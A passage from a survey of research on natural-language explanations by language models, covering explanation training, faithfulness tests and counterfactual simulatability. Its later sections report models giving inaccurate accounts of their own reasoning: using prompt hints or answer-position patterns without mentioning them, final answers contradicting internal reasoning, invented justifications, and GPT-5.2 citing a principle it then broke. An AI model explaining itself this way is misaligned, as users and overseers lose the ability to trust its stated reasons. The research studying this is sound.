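The harmful explanations were also about twice as long, averaging 60 and 62 tokens, compared with 29 for the helpful ones. Ross and colleagues tried to rule out length as the cause by cutting them to 96 tokens, the maximum for the helpful kind, and accuracy still fell. But with averages around 60, most were probably under 96 tokens already, so the two kinds still differed greatly in length. A better control would have cut the harmful ones to about 29 tokens, although this would also have removed much of their content.

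### MaRio: training on several rewards

If imitating human explanations limits a model, it could instead learn from scores given to its own explanations. Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*. Their method, MaRio, trains T5-Large (about 0.7 billion parameters) to explain before it answers.

GPT-3 explains and answers each training question five times, and T5 first learns from the attempts that reach the right answer. The resulting model is the baseline. T5 then generates its own explanations, which MaRio scores with four rewards.

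**Plausibility** comes from VERA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to judge commonsense statements. It gives each explanation a score from 0 to 1.

**Consistency** is a form of simulatability, measured by the probability of the correct answer. The observers are two smaller T5 models, one with access to the explanation and one without:

consistency = P(correct answer | question, explanation) − P(correct answer | question)

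**Diversity** penalises repetition. It multiplies the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are unique:

diversity = ∏ₙ (unique n-word sequences / all n-word sequences), for n = 2, 3, 4

The phrase "ease in ease in cutting" has four two-word sequences, three of them distinct, and its longer sequences are all distinct, so its score is 0.75.

**Task correctness** is 1 if T5's own answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

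MaRio extends an algorithm called Quark, which works with a single reward. It repeats these steps:

1. T5 writes new explanations and answers for the training questions.
2. For each reward, MaRio sorts the outputs into bins by score, with five bins for each explanation reward and two for correctness. Each bin has its own control token, a special symbol that stands for that level of quality.
3. T5 trains on the outputs together with their control tokens, and so learns what output goes with each level. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from the baseline model.

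At test time, the researchers supply the tokens for the highest bins. In the "Classic" version, T5 trains with all four sets of tokens from the start, while the "Additive" version introduces them one set at a time.

The table shows accuracy on five multiple-choice datasets, using the better version of MaRio for each. "Right answers only" is a simpler method that repeatedly retrains T5 on those of its own outputs that reach the right answer. The last column shows how often most raters preferred only MaRio's explanation when they compared it with the baseline's. All figures are in per cent:

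| Dataset | Baseline | Right answers only | MaRio | MaRio's explanation preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 57.6 | 61.6 | 65.1 | 83.2 |
| QuaRel | 77.0 | 79.5 | 79.9 | 75.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 63.7 | 65.9 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| NumerSense | 46.2 | 51.8 | 55.3 | 67.4 |
| QASC | 58.6 | 57.8 | 60.2 | 66.6 |

Accuracy and explanations both improved on every dataset. But the baseline already explains its answers, so these results can't show whether T5 would have been more accurate without explaining them.

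On OpenBookQA, MaRio was only 0.2 points more accurate than the method that kept only right answers, but raters preferred its explanations for 69.7% of questions and the other method's for 22.9%. A model's explanations can therefore improve a lot without much change in accuracy. Both methods averaged 0.55 on VERA, so raters were probably responding to something it doesn't measure.

Ramnath and colleagues added the correctness reward because accuracy was hard to improve with several rewards, and they got their best results with it included. The other three rewards don't depend on T5's answer, so T5 could earn them without answering any better. When they trained with the plausibility reward alone, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 61.7% on OpenBookQA and from 58.6% to 57.9% on QASC, although it rose on the other three datasets. Rewarding correctness alone lowered the average plausibility score on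 QASC from 0.44 to 0.42.

Adding rewards can create new problems. In a separate experiment, the team rewarded explanations that another language model judged factually correct. Asked whether a snow leopard can swim, T5 wrote "The snow leopard is a cat" twice, which is true but doesn't help answer the question. When the team added a reward for diversity, T5 stopped repeating itself but began leaving its explanations unfinished.

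Even the full method sometimes produced nonsense stated as fact. When the question was what can be used to navigate, with astronomy among the choices, MaRio generated the explanation that cilia are tiny hairs on the skin that can be used to navigate. The baseline's explanation was worse, since it mostly repeated the word "compass".

### Explaining first in a larger model

Two 2025 studies of models with about 7 billion parameters reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 datasets, with and without explanations before the answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, and the team kept only those that led to the right answer.

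Explaining lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets. It raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four maths datasets, where the explanation includes working that the label-only model has no room for. Accuracy also rose on school science questions, but not on most other tasks, such as sentiment, topic classification and paraphrase.

Zhu and colleagues examined 100 questions that only the label-only model got right. In 75 cases the explanation was illogical or missed the point. For example, the model explained that a news story about a Sun Microsystems conference concerned business, when the expected category was science and technology. In another 23 cases the explanation only restated the question. In the other two, the answer contradicted the explanation. Most of these errors could not arise in the same way if the model answered first.

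To find out why accuracy fell, the team replaced each explanation with the same number of placeholder tokens. Accuracy returned to about the level of the label-only model, and they conclude that the content of the explanations lowered it, not their length. The test does rule out the format and the extra tokens at test time as causes. But a fixed sequence of placeholders is very easy to predict, so it soon adds almost nothing to the training loss. The loss from real sentences stays high and could still have interfered with learning the answers.

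Poor explanations are a less likely cause here than with CoS-E, because the harm remained on some tasks when LLaMA-3.1-70B or GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations. It also remained when the team trained other models, including one with 13 billion parameters.

Zhu and colleagues argue that explanations help more on harder tasks. One of their measures of difficulty is the label-only model's accuracy, which they also subtract to calculate the gain. A low score leaves more room to improve, and a score that is low by chance makes the gain look larger, so some correlation would appear in any case. Their other measure is the length of a model's explanations for each task, which predicted the gain when LLaMA-2 wrote the explanations but not when GPT-3.5 did.

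Explaining also affected calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and took the share that agreed with the most common answer as the model's confidence. They then grouped the answers by confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) · |accuracy − average confidence|

Explanations reduced calibration error on 12 of the 18 datasets. On the five with the largest improvement, it fell from an average of 0.51 to 0.06. The label-only model had little chance of solving the maths problems but apparently gave the same wrong answer repeatedly. A model that is always 100% confident and right 45% of the time has a calibration error of 0.55, so higher accuracy alone would reduce its error. This helps explain why the changes in accuracy and calibration were so closely correlated (0.97).

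### A gain from explanations, and even from random words

Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, found the opposite when they trained Mistral-7B to rate conversations on a five-point scale for naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. Training with explanations gave a lower test loss for the ratings than training without them, for all three qualities on each of six datasets (18 combinations).

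Other language models wrote the explanations and most of the ratings, so the test mainly measures how well Mistral predicts those models' ratings. Human experts also rated 500 conversations. On these, adding explanations when training on a mixture of all six datasets reduced the squared error for naturalness by a third, from 0.0175 to 0.0117. But this set includes only conversations that two experts rated identically on all three qualities, so it leaves out the difficult cases.

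Shah and colleagues then replaced the explanations with random words. Words from a dictionary gave mixed results, but random words taken from the real explanations worked better than no explanations on every dataset. Real explanations worked better still. A jumble of words can't teach a model to reason about a conversation, so the researchers think the extra text acts as regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting the training ratings too closely. Models trained without explanations often began to overfit after one pass through the data.

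This conflicts with Ross and colleagues' finding that shuffled explanations do harm. One possible reason is that a shuffled explanation, unlike random words, is still a coherent argument, often for the wrong label, so a model trained on it may learn something false. The label-only models also had different weaknesses. Ross and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on held-out examples stopped improving, which limits overfitting and leaves less for regularisation to fix. But overfitting from repeated passes over the training data can't be the whole explanation, because Shah and colleagues trained the models in their random-word comparison for only one pass.

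### When explaining costs accuracy

Training a model to explain doesn't always make it less accurate. RExC, which drew on outside knowledge, had already come close to the best models that gave no explanations. Ross and colleagues' models often improved when training examples were scarce. The loss on commonsense questions appeared with CoS-E's explanations but not clearly with ECQA's.

The effect of explaining depends on whether the label or the explanation comes first. When the label comes first, explanations can affect the answer only through training, and accuracy in these experiments mostly changed by a few points or less. When the explanation comes first, the model can gain more than 40 points on maths, but the explanation can also lead it to a wrong answer on a question it would otherwise have got right. Ross and colleagues put the label first because Schuff and colleagues (2021) had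 found that this worked better in trained models. That order is sensible for inference and commonsense questions, but on maths it would lose most of the benefit.

The effect of model size is less certain. Larger models did better within the families that Ross and colleagues tested, but LLaMA-2-7B, about nine times the size of their largest model, still lost accuracy on most tasks. It gave its explanation before its answer, so its losses may be due more to bad explanations at test time than to a lack of capacity. Training the same models at several sizes, both to explain first and to answer first, would separate these two possible causes.

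Both 2025 studies trained models from 2023, so neither shows what happens to a current reasoning model. Such a model might lose less from explaining before it answers, because its explanations should contain fewer errors. But training it on short explanations written by a weaker model could make its reasoning worse.

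## Testing whether an explanation reflects the prediction, from 2020

Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful to the model by checking for something a faithful explanation would have to do, such as mention a word that changed the answer. They need such tests because accuracy can't show whether an explanation is faithful, and the model's actual reasons are usually not known well enough to compare with the explanation.

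### Do the answer and the explanation fail together?

The two tests that RExC passed came from Wiegreffe and colleagues, who had first applied them to joint models built on T5-Base.

The noise test, called robustness equivalence, adds random noise to the vectors that represent the input words. A model fails if its explanations turn to gibberish while its answers stay correct.

For example, when asked the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model answered "have fun" at noise variances up to 15 and gave a passable explanation, such as "eating a hamburger with friends is fun". At 20 it no longer gave a proper answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across the first version of CoS-E, accuracy fell most steeply between 15 and 20, and the explanations scored lowest at 20. The results on e-SNLI and the later version of CoS-E were similar, so the models passed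 the test.

A model can pass this test even if it would produce an equally fluent explanation for any answer. The explanation score was the variant of simulatability that measures how much an explanation helps an observer find the correct answer. T5 writes its explanation after its answer, so if noise makes it answer "indigestion", its explanation will probably support that answer and mislead the observer. The explanation score then falls together with accuracy. Very strong noise also stops the model from writing English, which ruins both the answer and the explanation, however they are connected.

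The other test, feature importance agreement, checks whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same input words. The importance of word i for the answer is

aᵢ = ‖∂ℓ/∂xᵢ‖₁

Here xᵢ is the vector for the word and ℓ is the model's raw score for its answer. A large value means that a tiny change to the word's vector would change the score a lot. For the explanation, Wiegreffe and colleagues added up these values over all the words the model wrote.

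They then hid the 10%, 20% or 30% of input words that mattered most for the explanation, retrained the model on the remaining text and measured its accuracy. Without retraining, the model might do badly just because it had never seen text with gaps. Accuracy fell more than when random words were hidden, so the words that mattered for the explanations also mattered for the answers. Hiding the words that mattered most for the answers also harmed the explanations more than hiding random words did. This held on all three datasets.

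A model can pass both tests and still give a false explanation of its answer. The model in the earlier example relies on the word "sleeping". That word is important for both its answer and its explanation, so hiding it damages both, and noise that obscures it could do the same. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore call passing "a necessary sanity check", not proof of faithfulness.

### Adjusting simulatability for label leakage

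Hase and colleagues' leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is meant to stop explanations from scoring well just by giving the answer away.

An explanation counts as leaking if an observer can guess the model's answer from it without seeing the question. Suppose n₁ of a model's n explanations leak and n₀ do not. Let S₁ be the simulatability of the leaking ones and S₀ that of the others. Ordinary simulatability weights each group by its size, while LAS weights the groups equally:

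simulatability = (n₁/n) · S₁ + (n₀/n) · S₀

LAS = ½ · (S₁ + S₀)

The difference can reverse a comparison. Here are two invented systems with 100 explanations each:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking explanations | 80 | 20 |
| Observer's accuracy on these, without and with the explanation | 70% → 100% | 70% → 100% |
| Other explanations | 20 | 80 |
| Observer's accuracy on these, without and with the explanation | 70% → 50% | 70% → 80% |
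| Simulatability | +20 points | +14 points |
| LAS | +5 points | +20 points |

System A has the higher simulatability because most of its explanations reveal the answer. Its other explanations make the observer worse at guessing. System B has the higher LAS score, and its explanations help the observer even when they don't reveal the answer.

The observer is usually another language model. Chan and colleagues report that Hase and colleagues trained a single observer, randomly hiding either the question or the explanation during training so that it would work with either one missing. Wiegreffe and colleagues report that its scores correlated moderately to highly with those of human observers.

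Weighting the two groups equally makes LAS unreliable when one group is small. A classifier can recover the label from about 97% of the human-written e-SNLI explanations, so half the score of a model that imitated them perfectly would depend on the remaining 3%. An explanation can also leak its label and still be a good reason for it, like the one about holding a stick.

### Testing the tests

In *FRAME*, Chan and colleagues gave four kinds of observer, all based on T5, the model's own answer as the explanation, which should earn the highest score of all. The score is the observer's gain in accuracy, in percentage points:

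| Observer | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model being explained | −7.3 | −34.4 | −35.6 |
| Pretrained, then trained on correct answers | −1.7 | 17.9 | 21.2 |
| Pretrained, then trained on the model's answers | 9.1 | 18.6 | 22.2 |
| Not pretrained, trained on the model's answers | 54.8 | 23.8 | 23.5 |

Wiegreffe and colleagues had used the second kind of observer, and Hase and colleagues had used one close to the third. On e-SNLI, giving the second kind the model's answer did not help it predict that answer. The model itself is useless as an observer because it always predicts its own answer from the question alone, so adding an explanation can only lower its score.

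Scores on e-SNLI are low because a pretrained observer can guess most of the answers from the two sentences alone. An observer that is already right 91% of the time can gain at most 9 points from an explanation. The score also depends on whether the model was right, because its mistakes are harder to guess and leave more for an explanation to add. With the third kind of observer, the scores for right and wrong answers on e-SNLI differed by 33 points, although the "explanation" was equally informative in both cases. With the observer that had no pretraining, the difference was 1.9 points.

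Chan and colleagues therefore recommend an observer without pretraining. But such an observer has very little knowledge, so it is less likely to reason like the model it stands in for. It was also less sensitive to meaning on the commonsense questions. When the team changed the meaning of the explanation, this observer's score moved by about 26 points on both versions of CoS-E, while the score of the pretrained observer trained on correct answers moved by more than 80 points.

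Chan and colleagues also tried to imitate a lack of pretraining in human annotators. Five annotators guessed the model's answers to 50 commonsense questions in ordinary English, and again with every letter shifted by one, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". Revealing the answer improved their guesses by 51.6 points in English and 71.6 points in code. This works as a check on the metric, but people could match a coded answer to a coded option without understanding either one. Chan and colleagues conclude that an explanation can get the highest possible score on these metrics while giving very little information about the model's reasoning, and that researchers should move beyond these metrics.

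### Inserting a word that changes the answer

A more direct approach is to change the input in a way that changes the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions the change. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) does this by adding words to the input. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the hypothesis became "A tall person in a blue suit", the model answered "contradiction" and explained, "A man is not a tall person." Adding "blue" changed the answer, but the explanation doesn't mention it, so it is counted as unfaithful.

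The team found such words in two ways. The first method inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. The other used an editor, a separate T5-Base trained to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. Each method tried four candidates at each of four positions in the input. The models under test were also T5-Base, in four designs that differed in whether one network or two produced the label and explanation, and in whether the explanation was written for a given label.

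The table shows the design with the most failures on each dataset, in per cent:

| Dataset | Examples where an insertion changed the answer | Of these, explanation omitted the insertion | Failures among all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 67.3 | 55.0 | 37.0 |
| CoS-E | 67.5 | 87.5 | 59.0 |
| ComVE | 61.8 | 84.0 | 51.9 |

The figures of 37% to 59% are the shares of examples for which the search found at least one failure, and a longer search would find more. They don't measure how often the models' ordinary explanations are unfaithful. Atanasova and colleagues say that the test covers only reasons for a changed answer and that its results should not be read as an overall rate.

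No design consistently produced more faithful explanations than the others. This counts against the idea, dating back to e-SNLI, that an explanation is more trustworthy when the model writes it before the answer.

The explanations omitted random words more often than the editor's words, and Atanasova and colleagues suspect this is because the random ones were too rare in the datasets. A model trained to imitate short human explanations may rarely use unusual adverbs. The omission would still leave the reader uninformed, but it may reflect the model's vocabulary more than a false account of its reasons.

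The team's other test turns the explanation into a new input. One model answered "neutral" for a pair of sentences and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers then gave it the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat". If the stated reason had been enough for "neutral", the model should have repeated that answer. Instead, it answered "entailment" and explained that one sentence rephrases the other.

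On e-SNLI, this test works only for explanations that fit certain templates, which covered 39% to 45% of the examples. About 17% to 24% of those failed. On ComVE, where the researchers could replace the sensible sentence with the explanation every time, 23% to 40% failed. The two tests show quite different gaps between the datasets, much as Dhaini and colleagues' two faithfulness metrics disagreed on half of the explanations they scored.

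### From yes-or-no scoring to a correlation

A model can always pass the insertion test by copying its whole input into its explanation, since the copy will mention every inserted word. Such explanations don't show which words mattered. Partly for this reason, *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel et al., 2024) replaced the test's yes-or-no scoring.

Their other reason was that the original test ignores how far an insertion moves the model's probabilities. A word that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% may change the answer and so count as influential, while a word that raises it from 1% to 49% may leave the answer unchanged and not count, despite its much larger effect.

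Their version measures the effect of an insertion as the total variation distance between the label probabilities before and after it:

I = ½ · Σ |p_after(y) − p_before(y)|

I is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to other labels. M is 1 if the new explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. The faithfulness score is the correlation between M and I over many insertions. Copying the input no longer helps, because M is then always 1 and doesn't vary with I. To score well, a model has to mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. Sun and colleagues measured CLUE's faithfulness in a similar way, but used the change in the model's uncertainty as the effect.

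*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters. In one, the hypothesis is that a teacher is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. Inserting "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed the model's answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", with an effect of 0.97, and the explanation mentioned the word. In the other, the premise describes an older man sweeping the ground and someone entering a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. Calling the building "greyish" changed the answer from "neutral" to "entailment", with an effect of 0.94. The explanation said only that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, which gave no sign that the building's colour had mattered.

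### Longer explanations mention more of everything

The 2025 study covers 75 models: 34 base models, which only continue text, and 41 instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow a user's requests. The open models range from 0.5 billion to at least 72 billion parameters. Each model saw ten worked examples from e-SNLI, ECQA or ComVE and was tested both answering first and explaining first. The researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs, making 20,000 insertions per dataset and keeping only the most natural-sounding 5% of the candidates. They asked the instruction-tuned models for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive".

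A longer explanation mentions more of the words that influenced the answer, but also more of those that didn't. Whether the correlation rises or falls as a result depends on how common influential words are. To show this, Siegel and colleagues simplified the score by recording only whether the answer changed. Let T be the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention, F the share of the others that they mention, and k the number of influential insertions for each uninfluential one. The correlation is then

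φ = √k · (T − F) / √((T·k + F) · ((1 − T)·k + 1 − F))

Suppose the same model can write in two styles, with these invented rates:

| | Long explanations | Short explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Influential insertions mentioned (T) | 80% | 50% |
| Other insertions mentioned (F) | 20% | 5% |
| φ if 10% of insertions are influential | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| φ if 50% of insertions are influential | 0.60 | 0.50 |

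The concise style looks more faithful when few inserted words change the model's answer, and the comprehensive style looks more faithful when many do. The explanations are the same in both cases, so the result depends on which words the researchers happened to insert. Words that changed the answer were very rare in the experiments. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer, and its concise explanations appeared more faithful than its comprehensive ones.

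Siegel and colleagues solve this by scoring all the lengths together. They plot T against F for each length instruction and measure the area under the curve that joins the points. This area, which they call F-AUROC, is 0.5 for a model whose explanations carry no information about which words mattered, and 1 for a perfect model. The two styles in the table together give 0.83, regardless of how common influential words are.

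By this measure, larger models were more faithful than smaller ones in the same family. All the faithfulness scores also rose with task accuracy, and F-AUROC correlated with it most strongly. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 mentioned more of the influential words while mentioning the same share of irrelevant ones, so they did not score higher just because they wrote more.

Instruction tuning often had no such effect. Instruction-tuned models were more faithful on ECQA as judged by the correlation, while base models were more faithful on e-SNLI. On both datasets, the shorter explanations had the higher correlation. The base models imitated the length of the human explanations in their prompts, which were shorter than the instruction-tuned models' explanations on e-SNLI and longer on ECQA. When Siegel and colleagues plotted T against F for Qwen2.5, the base and instruction-tuned versions of a given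 size often lay on the same curve, so in those cases tuning had made the explanations longer or shorter without making the model better at picking out what mattered.

Siegel and colleagues point out that explanations may become more faithful with scale because larger models solve tasks more as people do, rather than because they have better self-knowledge. If a task has one natural solution and the model is good enough to find it, a plausible explanation will also be faithful, so the model only needs to write what people would expect. This may account for the gain on commonsense tasks, but it would not help where the model's real reason is one that people would reject.

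The scoring is also crude because it looks for the inserted word or another form of it. It misses synonyms but would accept an explanation that calls the word irrelevant. If an inserted word gives a second good reason for an answer that already had a high probability, the probabilities barely change and the test counts the word as unimportant.

### Biased prompts and reasoning models

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful or merely plausible by putting a bad reason for choosing an answer in the prompt. Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested chain-of-thought reasoning this way in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, the correct option in every worked example was "(A)". Models often switched to "(A)" on new questions and wrote reasoning that supported it without mentioning the pattern. No sensible explanation would cite an option's position,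 so a model influenced by the pattern cannot give a faithful explanation just by writing what people expect.

These models explained before answering, so an explanation can be faithful in two senses. Siegel and colleagues call it causally faithful if the answer depends on it, and explanatorily faithful if it describes how the model decided. Biased reasoning can be causally faithful, because the model may follow it to the answer, but still leave out why the model argued for "(A)".

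Chen, Benton and colleagues ran similar tests on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put hints to the answer in the prompt and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

A reasoning model usually produces two accounts of its answer. It first works through the problem in a specially marked section, which users may not see, and then gives its answer with an explanation. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two accounts in eight open models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The tests used mathematics competition problems, harmful requests and questions about opinions. Some prompts contained a cue, such as the remark that most students had chosen A. Others changed the setting, such as by telling the model it was serving a paying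 user.

A reasoning model may give different answers to the same question even without a cue, so the team subtracted this background rate. If d₀ is how often two answers differ without the cue, and d₁ is how often an answer with the cue differs from one without it, the effect of the cue is roughly

(d₁ − d₀) / (1 − d₀)

If d₀ is 20% and d₁ is 40%, this gives 0.25. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the average effect of the cues was 0.45 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.13 for the largest one tested.

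The researchers then looked for three faults in the cases where the answer had changed. In the first, the model presents a different answer from the one its internal reasoning reached. In one example, the reasoning reached 70 but the final answer was 777. This fault occurred in more than 30% of the cases for the two smallest models. In the second, the answers agree but the explanation misrepresents how the model got there. In one example, the model's internal reasoning attributed a result that matched none of the options to a typo or a miscalculation, and the model then presented option A as correct. Yang, Wu and colleagues found this fault in every model. In the third, the model uses the cue or the setting without mentioning it in either the internal reasoning or the explanation.

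These rates apply only to cases where the answer had already changed, so they overstate how often the faults occur in general. The judge was another language model, GPT-4.1-mini. Its instructions for the second fault described how a model might guess and then invent a justification, which may have made it more likely to report that fault.

Asking for shorter responses seemed to make the omissions worse. When the prompt limited length, the share of Qwen3-8B's output used for internal reasoning fell from 78% to 33%, and the model became less likely to mention what had influenced it. The limit was the model's average length for the task, and generation stopped there, so some responses may have been cut off before the model could mention an influence.

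Even if the two accounts matched perfectly, both could be false, because the model also wrote the internal reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues had found that this reasoning sometimes left out hints the model had used.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests like these measure whether a model is consistent with itself, not whether its explanations are faithful. They define a faithful explanation as one that accurately describes how the model made its decision, but most of the tests only compare the model's outputs with one another.

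The objection is right that passing a test does not show that an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. Two models could always give the same answers and explanations, even though one works each problem out and the other has memorised the results. They would get identical scores on every test of behaviour, but an explanation that describes working the problem out could be true of only one of them.

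A failure in the insertion test does show that the explanation left out something that affected the answer. The researcher inserted a word and the answer changed, so the word made a difference, whatever happened inside the model. Atanasova and colleagues concede that the word may have worked indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the input, but maintain that the explanation should still point to it because the answer changed when the word appeared. This seems a fair standard for a complete explanation, though an explanation could meet it without accurately describing the whole decision.

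Parcalabescu and Frank had treated the use of probabilities, as in the 2024 correlation test, as helping to distinguish tests of faithfulness from tests of self-consistency. In response, Siegel and colleagues dropped the probabilities and recorded only whether the answer changed. This simpler score still explained 92% of the variation in the original one, so the probabilities add little in practice. The result doesn't refute the broader objection, because probabilities are outputs too.

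Looking inside the model also can't show by itself whether an explanation reflects the prediction. Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. This is close to feature importance agreement, and the model that relies on "sleeping" could do fairly well on it, because the word matters for both. A new premise in which the man really is asleep would expose that model. Its explanation implies that it would no longer answer "contradiction", and anyone can check whether it still does.

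## Predicting a model from its explanations, and training for faithfulness, 2023 to 2026

Researchers can also judge an explanation by how well it helps someone predict the model's answers to changed versions of the original question, or counterfactuals. They call this counterfactual simulatability.

Suppose a model reads a patient's record, predicts that he doesn't have heart disease, and explains that he is young and has normal cholesterol. The test has four steps:

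1. The researchers pick a related question, such as a record that differs only in the patient's age.
2. An observer sees the original record, the model's answer and the new record, and predicts the model's answer for the new one.
3. The observer predicts again after reading the explanation.
4. The model answers the new question, and the researchers score both predictions.

If the new patient is 70, the explanation should make the observer more likely to predict "heart disease". That prediction will tend to be right if age influenced the model's answer, and wrong if the model ignored age and mentioned it only because doctors usually do.

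In ordinary simulatability, the observer guesses the answer that the explanation supports, so Hase and colleagues had to adjust their version for label leakage. When the question changes, an explanation that gives away the old answer helps the observer much less. This test is also harder to pass than the insertion tests, where an explanation only has to mention the added word.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues applied this idea to large language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). They found that explanations from models including GPT-4 were often poor guides to the models' other answers, and that more plausible explanations were no better. But Mayne, Kang and colleagues point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that the earlier study measured the observer's accuracy only when the observer had the explanation. An observer who is right 80% of the time with an explanation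 may be right just as often without it.

Some of the related questions were also an unfair test of the explanations. In one case, the model's explanation was that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The new question was whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the observer would need the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which nobody would expect to find in an explanation about hummingbirds.

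### A gain for all 18 models

Mayne and colleagues added the missing baseline and took their related questions from real data. Six of their seven datasets consist of records, and the tasks were to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, whether an employee will leave, whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the outcome of a bank's marketing campaign. In these datasets, each related question was another record that differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, consists of questions about whom a self-driving car should spare. The team used 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset.

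They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with five other or overlapping language models as observers. Their score is the normalised simulatability gain (NSG), where A is the observers' accuracy:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

The numerator is the improvement from reading the explanation, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so the NSG is 34.7%. A score of 100% would mean that the explanations made the model fully predictable, and a negative score means that they made the observers' predictions less accurate.

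Every model had a positive average score, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The gains in accuracy were between 3.8 and 10.8 points. The score rose steadily with size within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no such trend among the proprietary models, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 28.4%. Longer reasoning made no clear difference to GPT-5.2's score and improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's only slightly.

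Part of the gain comes from correcting the observers' tendency to predict too often that changing a question would change the model's answer. When the model had given the same answer to both questions, observers without explanations wrongly predicted a change between 17% and 39% of the time, depending on the observer. With explanations, this fell to between 12% and 20%. An explanation doesn't have to be very faithful to reduce this error.

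GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the two observers that predicted best without explanations, gained only about 5 points when given explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12. The gap remains after normalising. The observers' accuracies give an NSG of about 24% for the first two and 33% to 36% for the others, although the first two judged fewer pairs. The score therefore depends on the observer as well as the explanation.

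### Does a model know itself better than others do?

Any sensible explanation might help the observers, whoever wrote it. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each family (Gemini 3 had only two). The table gives the NSG in per cent, and the last column is the second figure divided by the first:

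| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 91 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 95 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 88 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 92 |

A model's own explanation was better than another model's in every family, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning information a model has about itself that outsiders lack. The Gemma 3 models don't reason at length before answering, so their advantage can't come from rereading their own reasoning.

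In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's listed low pay, a junior position, age and education. The related record described someone with more education who had been at the company longer. All five observers correctly predicted GPT-5.2's answer for that record from its own explanation, and all five predicted it incorrectly from Claude's.

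Still, about nine-tenths of the gain remained after the swap, so most of what the observers learned was not specific to the model. The other tenth doesn't require a model to observe its own workings either. If GPT-5.2 has learned that new employees tend to quit, that association will affect both its answers and its explanations. Explanations that reveal the association are useful to an observer, but they needn't show how the model reached a particular answer.

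Mayne and colleagues also claim that the explanations contain information that an outsider couldn't derive from the model's inputs and outputs. Their experiment doesn't test this, because each replacement was another model's explanation of its own answer, and no model tried to explain another model's answers. An outsider that had studied several hundred of GPT-5.2's predictions about employees might well describe the patterns in them better than GPT-5.2 does.

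### Explanations that mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases for the ten models they list, most often for the smallest ones. The label is a bit harsh, because the definition includes some predictions that would have been wrong without the explanation.

In a Moral Machines dilemma given to GPT-5.2, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. Anyone who believed the explanation would have expected it to go straight on again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

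Explanations were least informative on this dataset, with an average NSG of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Some models scored below zero on it, including Gemma 3 12B at −30.4%. A model can therefore have a high average NSG even if its explanations make it harder to predict on one subject.

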